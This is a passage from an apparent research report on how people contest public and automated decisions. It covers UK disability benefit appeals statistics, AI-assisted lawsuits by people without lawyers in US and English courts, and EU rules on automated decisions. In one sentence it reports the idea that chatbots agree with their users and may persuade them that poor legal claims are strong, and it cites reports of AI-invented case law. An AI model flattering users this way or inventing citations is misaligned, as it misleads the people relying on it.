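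DWP's research in 2026 found similar obstacles in interviews with 37 PIP claimants, 20 of whom had not asked for a reconsideration. Some of the 20 were satisfied with the decision, but others were exhausted by the application or thought that a review would change nothing. Some could not remember the decision letter explaining how to challenge it. Among those who did ask, one had waited an hour and three-quarters on the phone, and another had gone into work while ill to use a printer.

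This evidence shows that people drop out for reasons unrelated to the strength of their case, but not how many do. Advice organisations mostly see people in difficulty, and 37 interviews are not enough to estimate a rate. Estimating it would require re-examining a random sample of refusals. DWP was already doing something close to this in 2014/15, when trained staff re-examined over 23,000 randomly chosen claims to measure fraud and error. But they sampled only people who were receiving a benefit, which excluded anyone DWP had wrongly refused. The Committee recommended adding refused claims, so that DWP could have used an existing survey to estimate the error rate needed to calculate a correction rate.

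A separate pilot in 2012 shows why such reviewers would need to talk to claimants as well as read their files. DWP and the courts service asked tribunal judges to give the main reason whenever they overturned a decision. Judges gave a reason for 64% of the 28,000 overturned decisions. In 63% of the cases with a reason, it was convincing oral evidence at the hearing. In 23% the judges drew a different conclusion from much the same facts, and in 13% there were new documents. A misapplied law or a significant error in a medical report was the main reason in only 1%. Most of these claimants had been entitled to the benefit, but an auditor who saw only the original file might have judged the refusal correct.

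### Splitting a change in appeals into its causes

Rizzotti and Tomlinson (2026), in *What is driving increases in tribunal backlogs?*, a report for the Institute for Fiscal Studies, a research institute, separate three reasons why the number of appeals can change. More people may apply for something, officials may refuse a different share of them, or people who are refused may become more or less inclined to appeal. The three multiply together:

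Appeals = applications × refusal rate × appeals per refusal

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so that each factor can be given a share of the change. Rizzotti and Tomlinson apply this to appeals about support for children with special educational needs, which rose from 4,277 in 2016–17 to 29,446 in 2025–26. Parents often appeal against the contents of a plan they have been granted, so here the authors leave out the refusal rate and use appeals per request. Requests rose from 55,235 to 162,702. Their share of the growth in appeals is:

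ln(162,702 ÷ 55,235) ÷ ln(29,446 ÷ 4,277) = 1.08 ÷ 1.93 = 56%

The other 44% comes from the rise in appeals per request, from 7.7% to 18.1%. For asylum appeals, they add a fourth factor, how fast the Home Office decides claims, because clearing a backlog produces many refusals in a short time, which people can then appeal.

For PIP, they list the rate at each stage rather than attempt an exact split. PIP has the extra reconsideration stage, and people who were awarded something can ask for more.

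| | 2019–20 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| PIP applications | 854,194 | 929,811 |
| First decisions that refuse PIP | 50.3% | 57.1% |
| Reconsiderations requested, as a share of first decisions | 41.9% | 32.4% |
| Reconsiderations that leave the decision unchanged | 66.3% | 74.4% |
| Appeals, as a share of unchanged decisions | 52.2% | 43.7% |
| Appeals | 94,745 | 86,820 |
| Success rate at the tribunal | 76% | 65% |

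At the 2019–20 rates, 1,000 first decisions would lead to 419 requests for reconsideration, of which 278 would fail, and 145 people would appeal. At the 2025–26 rates, there would be 324 requests, 241 failures and 105 appeals. Appeals per decision fell because people became less likely to request reconsideration and less likely to appeal when it failed. This happened even though DWP turned down a larger share of people at both the first decision and reconsideration, which should have produced more appeals.

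The 1,000 people are only an illustration, because Rizzotti and Tomlinson warn that their rates compare events recorded in the same year and do not follow the same cases. An appeal lodged in April 2025 may concern a decision from 2024, and the requests include disputes about reviews of existing awards. The mismatch matters because multiplying the number of applications by the rates for the last three stages gives a 21% fall in appeals, when the actual fall was 8%.

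Even the 8% fall in appeals is doubtful, because Scotland began replacing PIP with its own benefit in 2022. The 2019–20 figure covers Great Britain, while the later one covers only England and Wales. Applications in England and Wales alone rose by 22%, not 9%. If Scottish claimants accounted for the same share of appeals as of applications in 2019–20, appeals in England and Wales have risen by about 3%. The stage-by-stage rates at DWP are almost the same with Scotland left out, so the change in coverage doesn't explain the drop in requests for reconsideration.

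More refusals and fewer challenges could mean that people are losing the capacity to contest decisions, or that more people with weak claims are applying. The lower success rate at the tribunal fits the second explanation but, as with the invented agency in the first section, does not rule out the first. Rizzotti and Tomlinson estimate that 30–40% of people who request a reconsideration lose it and go no further, but nobody knows how many of them would have won an appeal.

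DWP publishes one dataset that follows the same decisions from start to finish, *Personal Independence Payment* (2026). It covers 3.6 million first decisions made after an assessment between January 2021 and December 2025. Claimants asked for a reconsideration of 20% of these decisions and appealed 7%, and tribunals overturned 3% at a hearing. DWP also changed 16% of the decisions it reconsidered and conceded 19% of the appeals. Together, DWP and the tribunals changed roughly 270,000 decisions, with tribunals responsible for only about 40% of the changes. This total is the numerator of a correction rate, but the denominator, the number of decisions that were wrong, is still missing.

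### The rise in 2026

Between April and June 2026 the tribunal received 46,000 social security appeals, 55% more than a year earlier, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026). It had 129,000 open cases at the end of June, up 63%, although the ministry thinks this count may be about 5,000 too high.

Rizzotti and Tomlinson, writing in July with data up to March, describe these appeals as relatively flat, with a recent spike. The two accounts are compatible. The previous edition of the Ministry of Justice's *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026) reported 146,000 appeals in 2025/26, up 10% on the year before, including 45,000 in the last quarter, up 32%. Subtracting the last quarter from each year leaves about 101,000 appeals in the first nine months of 2025/26 and 99,000 in the same months of the year before. Most of the year's growth therefore came after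 December.

The 55% figure also overstates the increase, because it is measured against spring 2025, which had unusually few appeals (30,000). Compared with the average quarter of 2024/25, the increase was closer to 40%. Appeals rose by only about 2% between the first and second quarters of 2026, so they seem to have levelled off at a higher number.

A likely cause lies in the internal review stage. The table shows PIP reconsiderations, using figures from DWP for 2025 and from the January and April editions of DWP's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026).

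| Quarter ending | Requests received | Requests cleared |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 70,000 | 63,000 |
| January 2026 | 64,000 | 75,000 |
| April 2026 | 74,000 | 91,000 |

In an answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Personal Independence Payment*, a minister said that DWP has cleared more reconsideration requests than it received since October 2025, and that this coincided with an increase in decision-making staff. The median reconsideration time fell from 87 days that October to 43 days the following April. Claimants cannot appeal until DWP has finished its reconsideration, so when DWP works faster, more of them reach the tribunal in the same period, as happened with asylum appeals when the Home Office made decisions faster.

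DWP cleared about 27,000 more reconsiderations in the quarter to April 2026 than a year earlier. If 34% to 37% of those claimants appealed, as in the tracked data, they would have brought 9,000 to 10,000 extra appeals. PIP appeals in April to June were up by about 9,300, which is within that range. However, the two periods overlap by only a month, and some of the agreement may be luck.

The queue at DWP cannot fully explain the rise, though. Universal Credit appeals rose by 48%, and appeals about Disability Living Allowance, now mainly a benefit for disabled children, nearly tripled. DWP also made an award to only 37% of new PIP claimants in the quarter to April 2026, compared with 43% a year earlier, so it had become less generous or was receiving weaker claims. Some people may be using AI to write their appeals, but these statistics would not show it.

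Many of the new appellants had challenged DWP months earlier, at a stage that the tribunal's figures leave out. To the extent that the rise came from the queue, it does not show that people have become more willing or able to contest decisions.

### When a delay becomes a loss

Social security appeals that ended in early 2013 had taken 18 weeks on average. In early 2026 the average was 35 weeks, and by the second quarter it was 37. The tribunal was receiving more than three times as many appeals in early 2013, so the number of appeals does not explain the longer waits. It now holds fewer hearings. Judicial sittings for these cases have declined since 2018/19 and fell by another 3% in 2025/26, the year appeals began to rise. Panels also adjourned 21% of listed hearings in 2025/26. Rizzotti and Tomlinson calculate that about 13% more sitting days would have stopped the backlog growing between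 2021/22 and 2024/25.

The published average wait covers only finished cases, so it reflects past waits. Dividing the number of open cases by the number the tribunal finishes in a quarter gives a rough estimate of how long a new appellant will wait. At the end of June 2026 that was 129,000 ÷ 31,000, or just over four quarters, about a year. The same calculation for June 2025 gives 36 weeks, close to the average the tribunal reported a year later.

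Delay does not by itself lower the correction rate, because a decision corrected late still counts as corrected. PIP claimants who win normally receive the money for the period they missed, but by then they may have taken out loans or fallen behind on rent, and a back payment does not undo that. Delay reduces people's practical capacity to contest decisions when the remedy comes too late to restore what they lost, or when the wait makes them abandon cases they would have won.

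One way to judge the wait for an appeal is to compare it with the length of the award. In the quarter to April 2026, 58% of new PIP awards were for two years or less. A claimant typically waited 18 weeks for the first decision, 6 for the reconsideration and 37 for the tribunal, or 61 weeks in total. If a two-year award runs from the date of the claim, more than half of it has passed by the time the tribunal rules. A nine-month award, the shortest that DWP made until April 2026, would already have expired. DWP now gives four-year awards to most people aged 25 or over, which makes the same wait less damaging.

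The effect of long waits on how many claimants drop out is harder to detect. Claimants told DWP's researchers that long waits left them feeling hopeless, yet appeals rose in 2026 while the tribunal was getting slower. The share of wrong decisions corrected within a time limit, such as six months, would fall both when corrections came late and when claimants dropped out.

Automation could lengthen the queue for appeals if it let a department refuse or reduce benefits faster while judges kept hearing appeals at the same pace. Nothing published about DWP shows this has happened. DWP completed reconsiderations faster in 2026, but it also had more staff working on them.

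### What the department automates

Case managers decide PIP claims, with one apparent exception. If a claimant does not return the health questionnaire by the deadline, DWP refuses the claim in what it calls an "automatic disallowance". This fixed rule requires no AI, and DWP's statistical bulletin does not specify whether software or staff apply it. The share of reconsiderations that changed a decision spiked in July 2021. DWP had altered the time allowed for returning the form, and it attributes the spike mainly to these automatic refusals. Officials apparently reversed many of them once they looked at the cases.

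Universal Credit, which accounts for a fifth of social security appeals, depends more on software. Its system calculates most monthly payments from the earnings that employers report to the tax authority. DWP has also used a machine-learning model to flag possibly fraudulent requests for advance payments for staff to check. Like the Dutch risk model, this model affects who is investigated and who has to wait. DWP's annual accounts outline the model, but its benefit statistics do not identify the claims that the model flagged.

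Several gaps in the data prevent anyone from linking an appeal to an automated decision. The Ministry of Justice breaks down appeals by benefit, but not by how DWP reached the decision. DWP's tracked data on PIP could in principle be used to make the link, but they exclude every decision made before an assessment, including the automatic refusals. The bulletin reports that 16% of new claims over five years ended without an assessment, but that figure combines unreturned forms with missed appointments and withdrawn claims.

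The tribunal could fairly easily publish separate appeal outcomes for different uses of software. Claimants must already send it the notice of their failed reconsideration when they appeal. That notice could record whether software made the original decision, calculated the amount or selected the claim for checking. Cases in Australia's Robodebt scheme were not marked in this way.

DWP has also shown that it can measure how new technology affects challenges. Since July 2023 it has offered a fully online PIP application in some postcodes, which account for about 8% of claims. Its evaluation compares these areas with others and covers requests for reconsideration, their outcomes and appeals. The online form doesn't change how DWP decides claims, but if DWP introduced decision software a few postcodes at a time, researchers could separate its effect from changes in applications, staffing and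 the length of the queue.

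## People using AI to bring claims: American federal courts and English judicial review

In the year to September 2025, Americans without a lawyer were parties to 41,490 new civil cases in the federal courts, up from an average of about 23,200 a year from 2005 to 2022. English courts have also received many more claims against public bodies since 2025. Judges and researchers in both countries suspect that chatbots have made it easier to sue. If so, AI has given people a new way to contest decisions in the same years that institutions were automating them.

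This is the main evidence against a simple account of erosion. But courts count the claims people bring, not the decisions they could have challenged, so their records cannot be used to calculate an appeal rate or a correction rate.

### American lawsuits without lawyers

*Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) analysed more than 4.5 million federal civil cases filed since 2005, leaving out prisoners' petitions and organised mass litigation. For most of that time, about 11% of cases had a self-represented party. The share barely moved during the 2008 recession or the surge in immigration cases under the first Trump administration. It was still 11.4% in fiscal year 2023, then rose to 14.5% in 2024 and 16.8% in 2025. Nearly all the growth came from people bringing cases without a lawyer, while the number defending themselves without one fell slightly.

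The rise in self-representation roughly fits what one would expect if AI were the cause. Shah and Levy grouped 86 categories of lawsuit by how often people represented themselves before AI. The self-represented share rose sharply where it was already fairly high, as in civil rights and foreclosure cases. It hardly changed in fields such as patents and product liability, where a case takes much more than a well-written opening document. In all but six states, self-represented filings in 2025 also exceeded their highest annual level before 2023, so a change in one court's rules is unlikely to explain the rise.

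Shah and Levy also looked for AI in complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit. They ran 200 complaints from each year between 2019 and 2026 through a commercial detector. It flagged one of the 800 from before 2023, then 1% in 2023, 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18% in early 2026. With only 200 documents, the 2026 figure could be anywhere from about 13% to 24%. The share of self-represented plaintiffs who used AI may well be higher than 18%, because the sample includes complaints by lawyers and comes from a public archive with too few complaints by self-represented people.

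Shah and Levy argue that the break after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 is hard to explain if AI played no part, but they do not claim that AI caused the rise. Everyone gained access to the same chatbots at once, so they have no comparison group of courts or litigants without AI and can only compare the years before and after the release.

Cohen-Sasson's *The New Pro Se* examines the timing more formally, using 2.8 million federal filings from 2008 to 2025. It uses an interrupted time series, which fits a line to the share of plaintiffs without a lawyer before ChatGPT, extends that line, and tests whether later figures jump above it or climb more steeply. The share grew by less than 0.1 percentage points a year before ChatGPT and by about 3 points a year afterwards. The immediate jump was too small to distinguish from chance, but the change in slope was clear, and by the end of 2025 the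 share was about 8 points above the extended line. This pattern is consistent with people gradually taking up AI, but also with any other cause that built up after 2022.

Tomlinson and Meers (2026), in *Will AI Create a Caseload Problem for Justice?*, make a more general criticism of attributing rising caseloads to AI: it is not yet clear where AI is responsible, to what extent, or how. It might alert people that they have a legal problem, direct them to the right court, or just write the document. The first section suggested that tools for cheaper filing probably help mostly people who already recognise their injury. A chatbot that tells someone a refusal letter may be unlawful would also help them recognise it.

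Cohen-Sasson analyzes the text of 12,842 complaints by self-represented people to roughly estimate how much of the rise AI drafting could explain. The complaints come from two fields where self-represented people's share grew strongly, civil rights and a residual group called "other statutory" cases. The measure combines three features associated with AI prose: sentences of more even length, a high density of words that chatbots overuse, and a more varied vocabulary. Cohen-Sasson flags a complaint as AI-consistent if it ranks high enough on the three together. Some people wrote like this before ChatGPT, so Cohen-Sasson subtracts the share of earlier complaints that would have qualified.

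The remaining increase was 13.9 percentage points among freely written complaints, 4.3 among those on court forms, and 9.8 overall. Meanwhile, self-represented plaintiffs went from filing 4,152 cases a quarter to 6,423, so about 35% of the later cases were additional. Even if nobody would have brought the AI-sounding cases without AI, they would explain less than a third of the increase in filings. The other additional plaintiffs may have used AI less visibly, for advice or light editing, or had reasons to sue unrelated to AI.

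### Whether the additional cases are weaker

The outcomes of recent and older lawsuits are hard to compare because many recent ones have not finished. Shah and Levy illustrate this with a court where half of all cases take 6 months and half take 18. Cases filed several years ago took a year on average. Only the quick cases filed ten months ago have ended, so cases appear to be finishing twice as fast. If the quick cases are mostly dismissals, recent plaintiffs will also appear to lose more often.

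To solve this, they keep only cases filed at least 180 days before the data end and count only what happened in each case's first 180 days, so that old and new cases have the same amount of time to finish. However, this leaves out slower cases, which may be stronger.

Outcomes hardly changed by this measure. Judges dismissed 60% of the self-represented cases that ended within 180 days before AI and 63% afterwards. Settlements rose from about 20% to 23%, outright losses fell from 19% to 13%, and outright wins stayed below 1%. Cases took about as long as before. Shah and Levy conclude that the quality of cases has not detectably changed.

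However, the overall dismissal rate could hide a difference between old and new kinds of case. About 31% of the self-represented cases filed in fiscal years 2023 to 2025 were additional cases, above the earlier yearly average. If judges kept dismissing 60% of the others, they must have dismissed about 70% of the additional ones for the overall rate to be 63%. The rise in settlements, though, is evidence against the additional cases having fared worse.

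Cohen-Sasson compares AI-flagged complaints with unflagged ones from the same period and finds a clearer gap. Among freely written complaints whose cases had ended, judges dismissed 61.1% of the flagged ones and 53.6% of the others. Flagged cases were also more likely to end before the defendant had answered (48% against 39%). Yet the flagged complaints looked more professional, with a median of 6.0 legal citations per thousand words against 4.4. Few cases reached a judgment for either side. Plaintiffs won 3 of the 47 flagged cases that did and 28 of the 333 unflagged ones, too few to show a difference.

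| | Shah and Levy | Cohen-Sasson |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Self-represented cases before and after AI | Flagged and unflagged complaints, all after ChatGPT |
| Fields | All civil cases except prisoners' petitions and mass litigation | Civil rights and other statutory cases |
| Treatment of unfinished cases | Same 180-day window for every case | Leaves them out |
| Dismissals | 60% before, 63% after | 61.1% flagged, 53.6% unflagged |
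| View of case quality | No detectable change | Better-looking complaints that do worse |

The two results are compatible. Flagged complaints made up 406 of the 2,317 finished cases in Cohen-Sasson's comparison, or 17.5%. If judges dismiss them 7.5 points more often, the dismissal rate for all self-represented cases rises by only about 1.3 points, which would be hard to detect in a study that pools flagged and unflagged cases.

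Part of Cohen-Sasson's gap may exist because some cases are unfinished. AI-sounding complaints became more common each year, so the flagged ones are newer on average, and those that have already ended are more likely to be the quick ones. Cohen-Sasson acknowledges that this could distort the result. Applying a fixed window to both groups would show how much of the gap remains. Errors in the flag probably make the gap look smaller than it is, because they put some complaints in the wrong group.

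Cohen-Sasson offers three explanations for the gap, but the study cannot separate their effects. Chatbots may be good at adding citations but bad at setting out the particular facts that American judges look for. Easier drafting may lead people to file weaker cases. Chatbots also tend to agree with their users, which may convince people that a poor claim is a good one.

### Which lawsuits challenge a public decision

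Many of the additional American lawsuits have little to do with decisions by public bodies. Consumer credit and foreclosure cases are mostly disputes with lenders. Civil rights suits are often against a police force or a city, but they can also be against a business. Neither study breaks down the growth by type of defendant. The court database records when the federal government is a party, so researchers could count those suits, but that count would miss cases against states and cities.

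The closest American equivalent to the appeals in earlier sections is a lawsuit asking a judge to review an agency's decision, such as a refusal of disability benefit. There is little sign of a surge in such lawsuits. Shah and Levy classify disability benefit cases as complex, and the self-represented share barely moved in their complex categories. In Cohen-Sasson's data, the share fell by 2.3 points in Social Security cases and by 3.7 points in immigration cases. These findings are hard to reconcile with Shah and Levy's remark that immigration and benefit appeals were among the categories with the largest increases. The number of self-represented people could still have risen in both fields if cases with lawyers grew faster.

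Vermont is a clear exception. Its federal court used to receive about 45 self-represented cases a year, but in fiscal 2024 it received 1,121. According to Shah and Levy, nearly all the growth came from immigrants asking the court to order the federal immigration agency to decide overdue applications, some of which had been pending for more than two years. Online groups had identified Vermont as a fast court and shared instructions for suing there. One widely read guide described drafting the petition with Microsoft Copilot and paying a freelance lawyer $150 to check it.

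These plaintiffs helped each other, but each asked for a decision on a single application. A successful plaintiff may move ahead of others in the queue without changing how the agency handles it. Cheaper lawsuits can therefore lead more people to contest decisions without increasing their collective power to do so.

### English judicial review

Judicial review is a better test because every claim is against a public body. The claimant asks the Administrative Court, part of the High Court, to rule that the body acted unlawfully. *Rising Caseloads in Judicial Review* (Guy and Tomlinson, 2026) reports 2,953 applications in England and Wales in 2024, 3,647 in 2025 and 2,630 in the first half of 2026.

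| | Applications | Change from 2024 | Change from 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2,953 | – | – |
| 2025 | 3,647 | +24% | – |
| 2026, if the second half matches the first | 5,260 | +78% | +44% |

Guy and Tomlinson report smaller increases for 2026, 56% and 36%, which do not follow from their own counts. The table's projection assumes that applications stay level in the second half of the year. They had nearly levelled off by the summer. Legal Futures reported 1,305 in the first quarter (*County court delays continue to fall, figures show*, 2026) and 1,328 in the second (*Record number of claims lodged at the county court*).

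Judicial review claims have grown most outside immigration, in fields such as housing, planning and social security. Smulian (2026) reports in *Second quarter of 2026 sees 42% rise in judicial review applications* that local authorities overtook the Home Office as the most frequent defendant that quarter, with 410 applications compared with the Home Office's 400. Solicitors Journal's *Judicial review claims rise significantly* reports that the president of the Law Society, which represents solicitors, attributes the rise mainly to education, housing and homelessness cases. Councils may have been making more unlawful decisions in those fields, in which case claims would have risen even without AI.

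The Administrative Court's *Admin Court User Group Meeting Minutes* (2026) record that Mr Justice Chamberlain, the judge in charge, told lawyers in June that the court had received about 5,500 claims over the previous year, up from just under 4,000. He said the court suspected that people without lawyers were now using AI to help them file claims. Minutes of the court's *Combined User Group Meeting* (2026) in the north of England record that a deputy judge had dealt with 40 cases in a fortnight, all brought by people without lawyers, and that many if not all showed clear signs of AI use.

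This testimony comes from people who read the claims, but it does not show how many claimants would have sued without AI. A useful first step would be to publish quarterly figures on how many judicial review claimants have no lawyer. The Ministry of Justice's *Civil Justice Statistics Quarterly* (2026) reports legal representation in defended county court cases but not in judicial review.

Australia's Fair Work Commission, a tribunal for workplace disputes, reports a similar rise. According to Tomlinson and Meers, it had a little over 30,000 cases a year until 2023, about 40,000 in 2023–24 and 44,000 in 2024–25, with 50,000 to 55,000 projected for 2025–26. The commission's president, Adam Hatcher, regards AI as the only reasonable explanation for most of the increase. The timing casts some doubt on his view, because the first large jump came in 2023–24, when Shah and Levy's detector still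 found AI in only a few percent of American complaints.

Guy and Tomlinson say that ombudsmen for public services are also seeing more cases. They expect AI to affect complaints to ombudsmen more than judicial review, because complaining usually costs little or nothing. If AI has caused the growth in a procedure as demanding as judicial review, it has probably affected ordinary complaints at least as much.

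### The permission stage as a test

A judicial review can go ahead only if a judge gives permission, and judges refuse permission when a claim is not arguable. If AI were mainly producing hopeless claims, the share given permission should fall as applications rise. The table shows the status of each quarter's applications when the ministry first published figures for that quarter, so each group had roughly the same time to reach a judge, much as in Shah and Levy's 180-day window.

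| Applications made in | Number | Permission granted | Permission refused | Granted, as a share of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October to December 2025 | about 1,100 | 33 | 95 | 26% |
| January to March 2026 | 1,305 | 42 | 123 | 25% |
| April to June 2026 | 1,328 | 53 | 130 | 29% |

The share of applications granted permission did not fall while the number of applications rose by about a fifth. Judges can also label a claim "totally without merit". When the Ministry of Justice first published its figures for the quarter in late 2024, judges had done so in 13 of the 120 cases from that quarter that had reached them, or 11%. A year later, they had done so in 21 of about 170, or 13%. These numbers are too small to show a change.

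The result is weak evidence against the idea that worthless claims explain the rise. Applications began to climb in spring 2025, so the table has no quarter from before the increase. Only 14% of the latest quarter's applications had led to a grant or refusal. The rest include claims still waiting for a judge, which may be the weakest. A court lawyer told a February meeting of the Administrative Court (2026) and its users that AI-assisted claims by people without lawyers were taking longer to prepare and decide. The outcomes can't be properly compared with 2024 until the ministry publishes them again for the same quarters, a year or more later.

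### Wider access, or more claims with no more success

Cohen-Sasson distinguishes access to drafting from access to a remedy. A chatbot may let many more people produce a legal document without any more of them winning. A constant success rate as claims increase is evidence against that possibility, because if twice as many people sue and the same share succeed, twice as many people win. If AI were adding only hopeless claims, the number of successes would stay the same and the success rate would fall.

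By this test, the evidence suggests that access has widened. The number of self-represented American cases that settled within 180 days rose from about 390 a quarter before AI to more than 900 a quarter by spring 2025. In England, the number of claimants who quickly obtained permission rose from 33 to 53 in two quarters, though some of that rise may be because the court worked faster.

Neither figure counts people who got a wrong decision changed. The terms of the American settlements are unpublished, and some defendants may have paid small sums just to end the case. Permission is only the first stage of a judicial review. Of about 3,700 applications made in 2025, 100 had reached a final hearing when the ministry published its figures in March 2026, and claimants had won 23 of them. Other cases will have ended earlier because the public body agreed to reconsider, but the count of wins excludes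 these. Even a real increase in wins would raise the correction rate only if wins grew faster than wrong decisions.

The people gaining access seem to include newcomers. In Cohen-Sasson's sample, 79% of the AI-flagged complaints came from people who had not appeared in it before, compared with 70% of the others, so serial litigants do not explain the rise. Poorer people have benefited less than others, but they have not been left out. The share of self-represented plaintiffs who had their court fee waived fell from 42% to 36%, but because the total grew by more than half, this still implies about 30% more fee-waiver cases per quarter.

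### How courts and tribunals are responding

AI has increased the work in each case as well as the number of cases. By the second quarter of 2025, docket entries per court from self-represented cases were 158% above their average before AI. Docket entries are the filings, orders and hearing notices in a case's official record, and Shah and Levy counted those from each case's first 180 days. About two-thirds of the growth came from more cases and one-third from more activity in each, according to the logarithmic method used for benefit appeals. Entries per self-represented case rose from 16.9 to 23.3. They also rose in cases where everyone had a lawyer, from 18.2 to 22.5, perhaps because lawyers use AI too.

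Judges disagree about whether AI makes their work harder. According to *Justice Carr Says AI Helps Judges Digest Lawyerless Filings* (Austin, 2026), the head of the judiciary in England and Wales told lawmakers that some judges find AI-assisted submissions easier to follow. By contrast, Law360's *Property Lawyers Battle Flood Of AI-Generated Claims* reports that lawyers are complaining about long and often meritless challenges, including planning objections and judicial reviews, that cite law AI invented.

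Sir Colin Birss, who became head of civil justice in November 2026, accepts both points. Rose (2026), in *Birss eyes page limit for litigants in person to state their case*, reports his view that chatbots are far worse than a lawyer but better than no help, which is what most of these litigants had before. With a chatbot, they often make more relevant points than they would have made alone. But one litigant had recently filed a 300-page written argument. Birss proposes a limit of perhaps five pages to explain the case, with as many supporting documents as the person wants. Higher courts already impose page limits on lawyers. Such a limit should do little harm to people using AI, which can shorten a text as easily as lengthen it. It could be harder on people who write without help.

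Other responses also leave the right to sue intact. The Fair Work Commission is changing its forms so that applicants must disclose any use of AI. If they answer honestly, researchers would have a direct record of who used AI to compare with outcomes, which both American studies lacked. *Court allows successful LiPs to recover cost of AI legal research tool* (Rose, 2026) describes how an English High Court judge let successful litigants without a lawyer recover the £1,488 they had paid for a subscription to such a tool.

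The Administrative Court also issued new guidance on urgent applications in October 2026, warning that their growing number was putting significant pressure on judges and staff, according to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Administrative Court publishes 2026 judicial review guide and issues new practice statement*. Restricting urgent applications could do more damage than a page limit, because a ruling next month would be little help to someone facing eviction next week.

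Institutions may eventually go further and cut people's rights. The American law professor Yonathan Arbel has argued that this may happen as rights become easier to use. Legislators can grant a generous right of appeal when they expect few people to use it. Medicare Advantage insurers, for example, handled about 470,000 appeals in 2024, and would have had 4.1 million if AI had helped people appeal every denial. An institution facing that many appeals could raise fees, shorten deadlines or abolish a stage of appeal. Such measures would also stop people with good cases, including those who had never used AI.

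Courts could instead process more claims by using AI themselves. The Administrative Court is discussing whether its administration could use AI, and the Administrative Justice Council, an advisory body, wants AI to be the next phase of tribunal reform, according to Legal Futures' *Introducing AI “should be next phase of tribunal reform”*. Shah and Levy report that guidance from 2024 bars American federal judges from drafting opinions with AI. They suggest relaxing it or creating a new lower court that would sort the simplest cases mostly by AI.

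Sorting claims automatically would save judges' time, but a person challenging an automated decision might then have the challenge rejected by another automated system. Birss says that England would need legislation to let AI decide cases in place of judges.

None of the measures adopted so far clearly reduces people's capacity to contest decisions, but congestion may be reducing it without any change in the rules. In June 2026 the Administrative Court in Leeds was deciding 30% of paper applications within three months, up from 13% but below the target of 60%. Lawyers using the court in London complained that they could not reach staff by phone about urgent hearings, and Chamberlain acknowledged that people without lawyers were taking up much of the staff's time.

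Attendees at the same meeting heard that staff without legal training had been rejecting claims for legal reasons, which the court had already recognised as an error. The minutes do not connect this with AI, but staff have more opportunities to make the mistake when they handle more claims. A claim they wrongly reject never reaches the permission stage, so it would not appear among the refusals of permission.

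If England adopts a page limit, the permission figures could show whether it works as intended. If applications fell but the number granted permission did not, that would suggest the limit had deterred only weak claims. If both numbers fell, people with arguable cases would probably have given up as well.

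## European law: the right to contest and the duty to publish complaint figures

Since 2018, European Union law has given people a right to contest some automated decisions, including decisions about loans, jobs and benefits, but it does not require anyone to count how often people use this right. It does require online platforms to publish detailed figures on the posts they remove, the complaints they receive and the decisions they reverse, though these figures mostly concern social media posts and accounts.

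### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article covers fixed-rule software as well as trained models. It allows such decisions when a contract makes them necessary, when EU or national law authorises them, or when the person has explicitly consented.

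In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. A public agency more often relies on a law that authorises the automation. That law must contain suitable safeguards, and the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has held that these include at least the same three rights.

Article 22 does not specify how the human reviewer should examine a case, and the reviewer can work for the organisation that made the decision. It therefore guarantees only an internal review, and anyone who wants an external one has to go to a regulator or a court. The article also covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and an organisation can argue, as UnitedHealth does about nH Predict, that its staff make the decisions and the software only helps them.

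The CJEU narrowed that loophole in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that sells lenders scores predicting whether people will repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that the lenders made the decisions.

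In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks refused a consumer loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. If the CJEU had held otherwise, only the lender would have owed OQ an explanation, and lenders generally do not know how SCHUFA calculates its scores.

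This test depends on how people use a score. Researchers can measure that by checking how often staff depart from the score. The Dutch risk model is a harder case than SCHUFA because a high score led only to a check by an employee.

OQ complained to the regulator in October 2018, and the CJEU ruled more than five years later. The ruling only interpreted the law and left the German court to decide her case. SCHUFA had argued that the CJEU should not hear the matter, partly because it had already erased the disputed score. The judges heard it anyway because they presume that a national court's questions about EU law are relevant. In Australia, by contrast, the government ended the first Robodebt test case by cancelling the debt.

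The CJEU also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person affected never invokes it. A regulator can therefore act before anyone contests a decision. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links an €825 million fine on Uber to Article 22. Such a fine can push a company to change its system, but it would not appear in any appeal or overturn rate.

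### What a company has to explain

The second major case began when an Austrian phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the case.

An Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by not giving a woman meaningful information about the logic of its assessment of her. The ruling was final, but she had to go to another court to enforce it, and that court asked the CJEU what the company had to disclose.

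According to the CJEU's press release on its judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company that automates credit assessments must describe the procedure it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. One suitable way is to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because it is neither a concise nor an intelligible explanation. If the company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see. National law cannot contain a general rule that denies access whenever trade secrets are involved.

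Suppose a company tells a rejected customer that she would have passed if she had lived at her address two years longer. She can check whether the company recorded the right address and date, and may find an error quickly. But in Stewart's terms she still has an explanation without evidence. The procedure for trade secrets could at least put the evidence before a judge.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

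The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI systems, adds another right to an explanation. Under the current text, reproduced in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person can ask an organisation to explain the main elements of a decision and the role AI played in it. The right applies when the organisation based the decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

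Unlike Article 22, this right also covers decisions that a human made with the help of AI. It would suit many of the cases in earlier sections, in which software advised or selected and an employee decided. But it has several limits:

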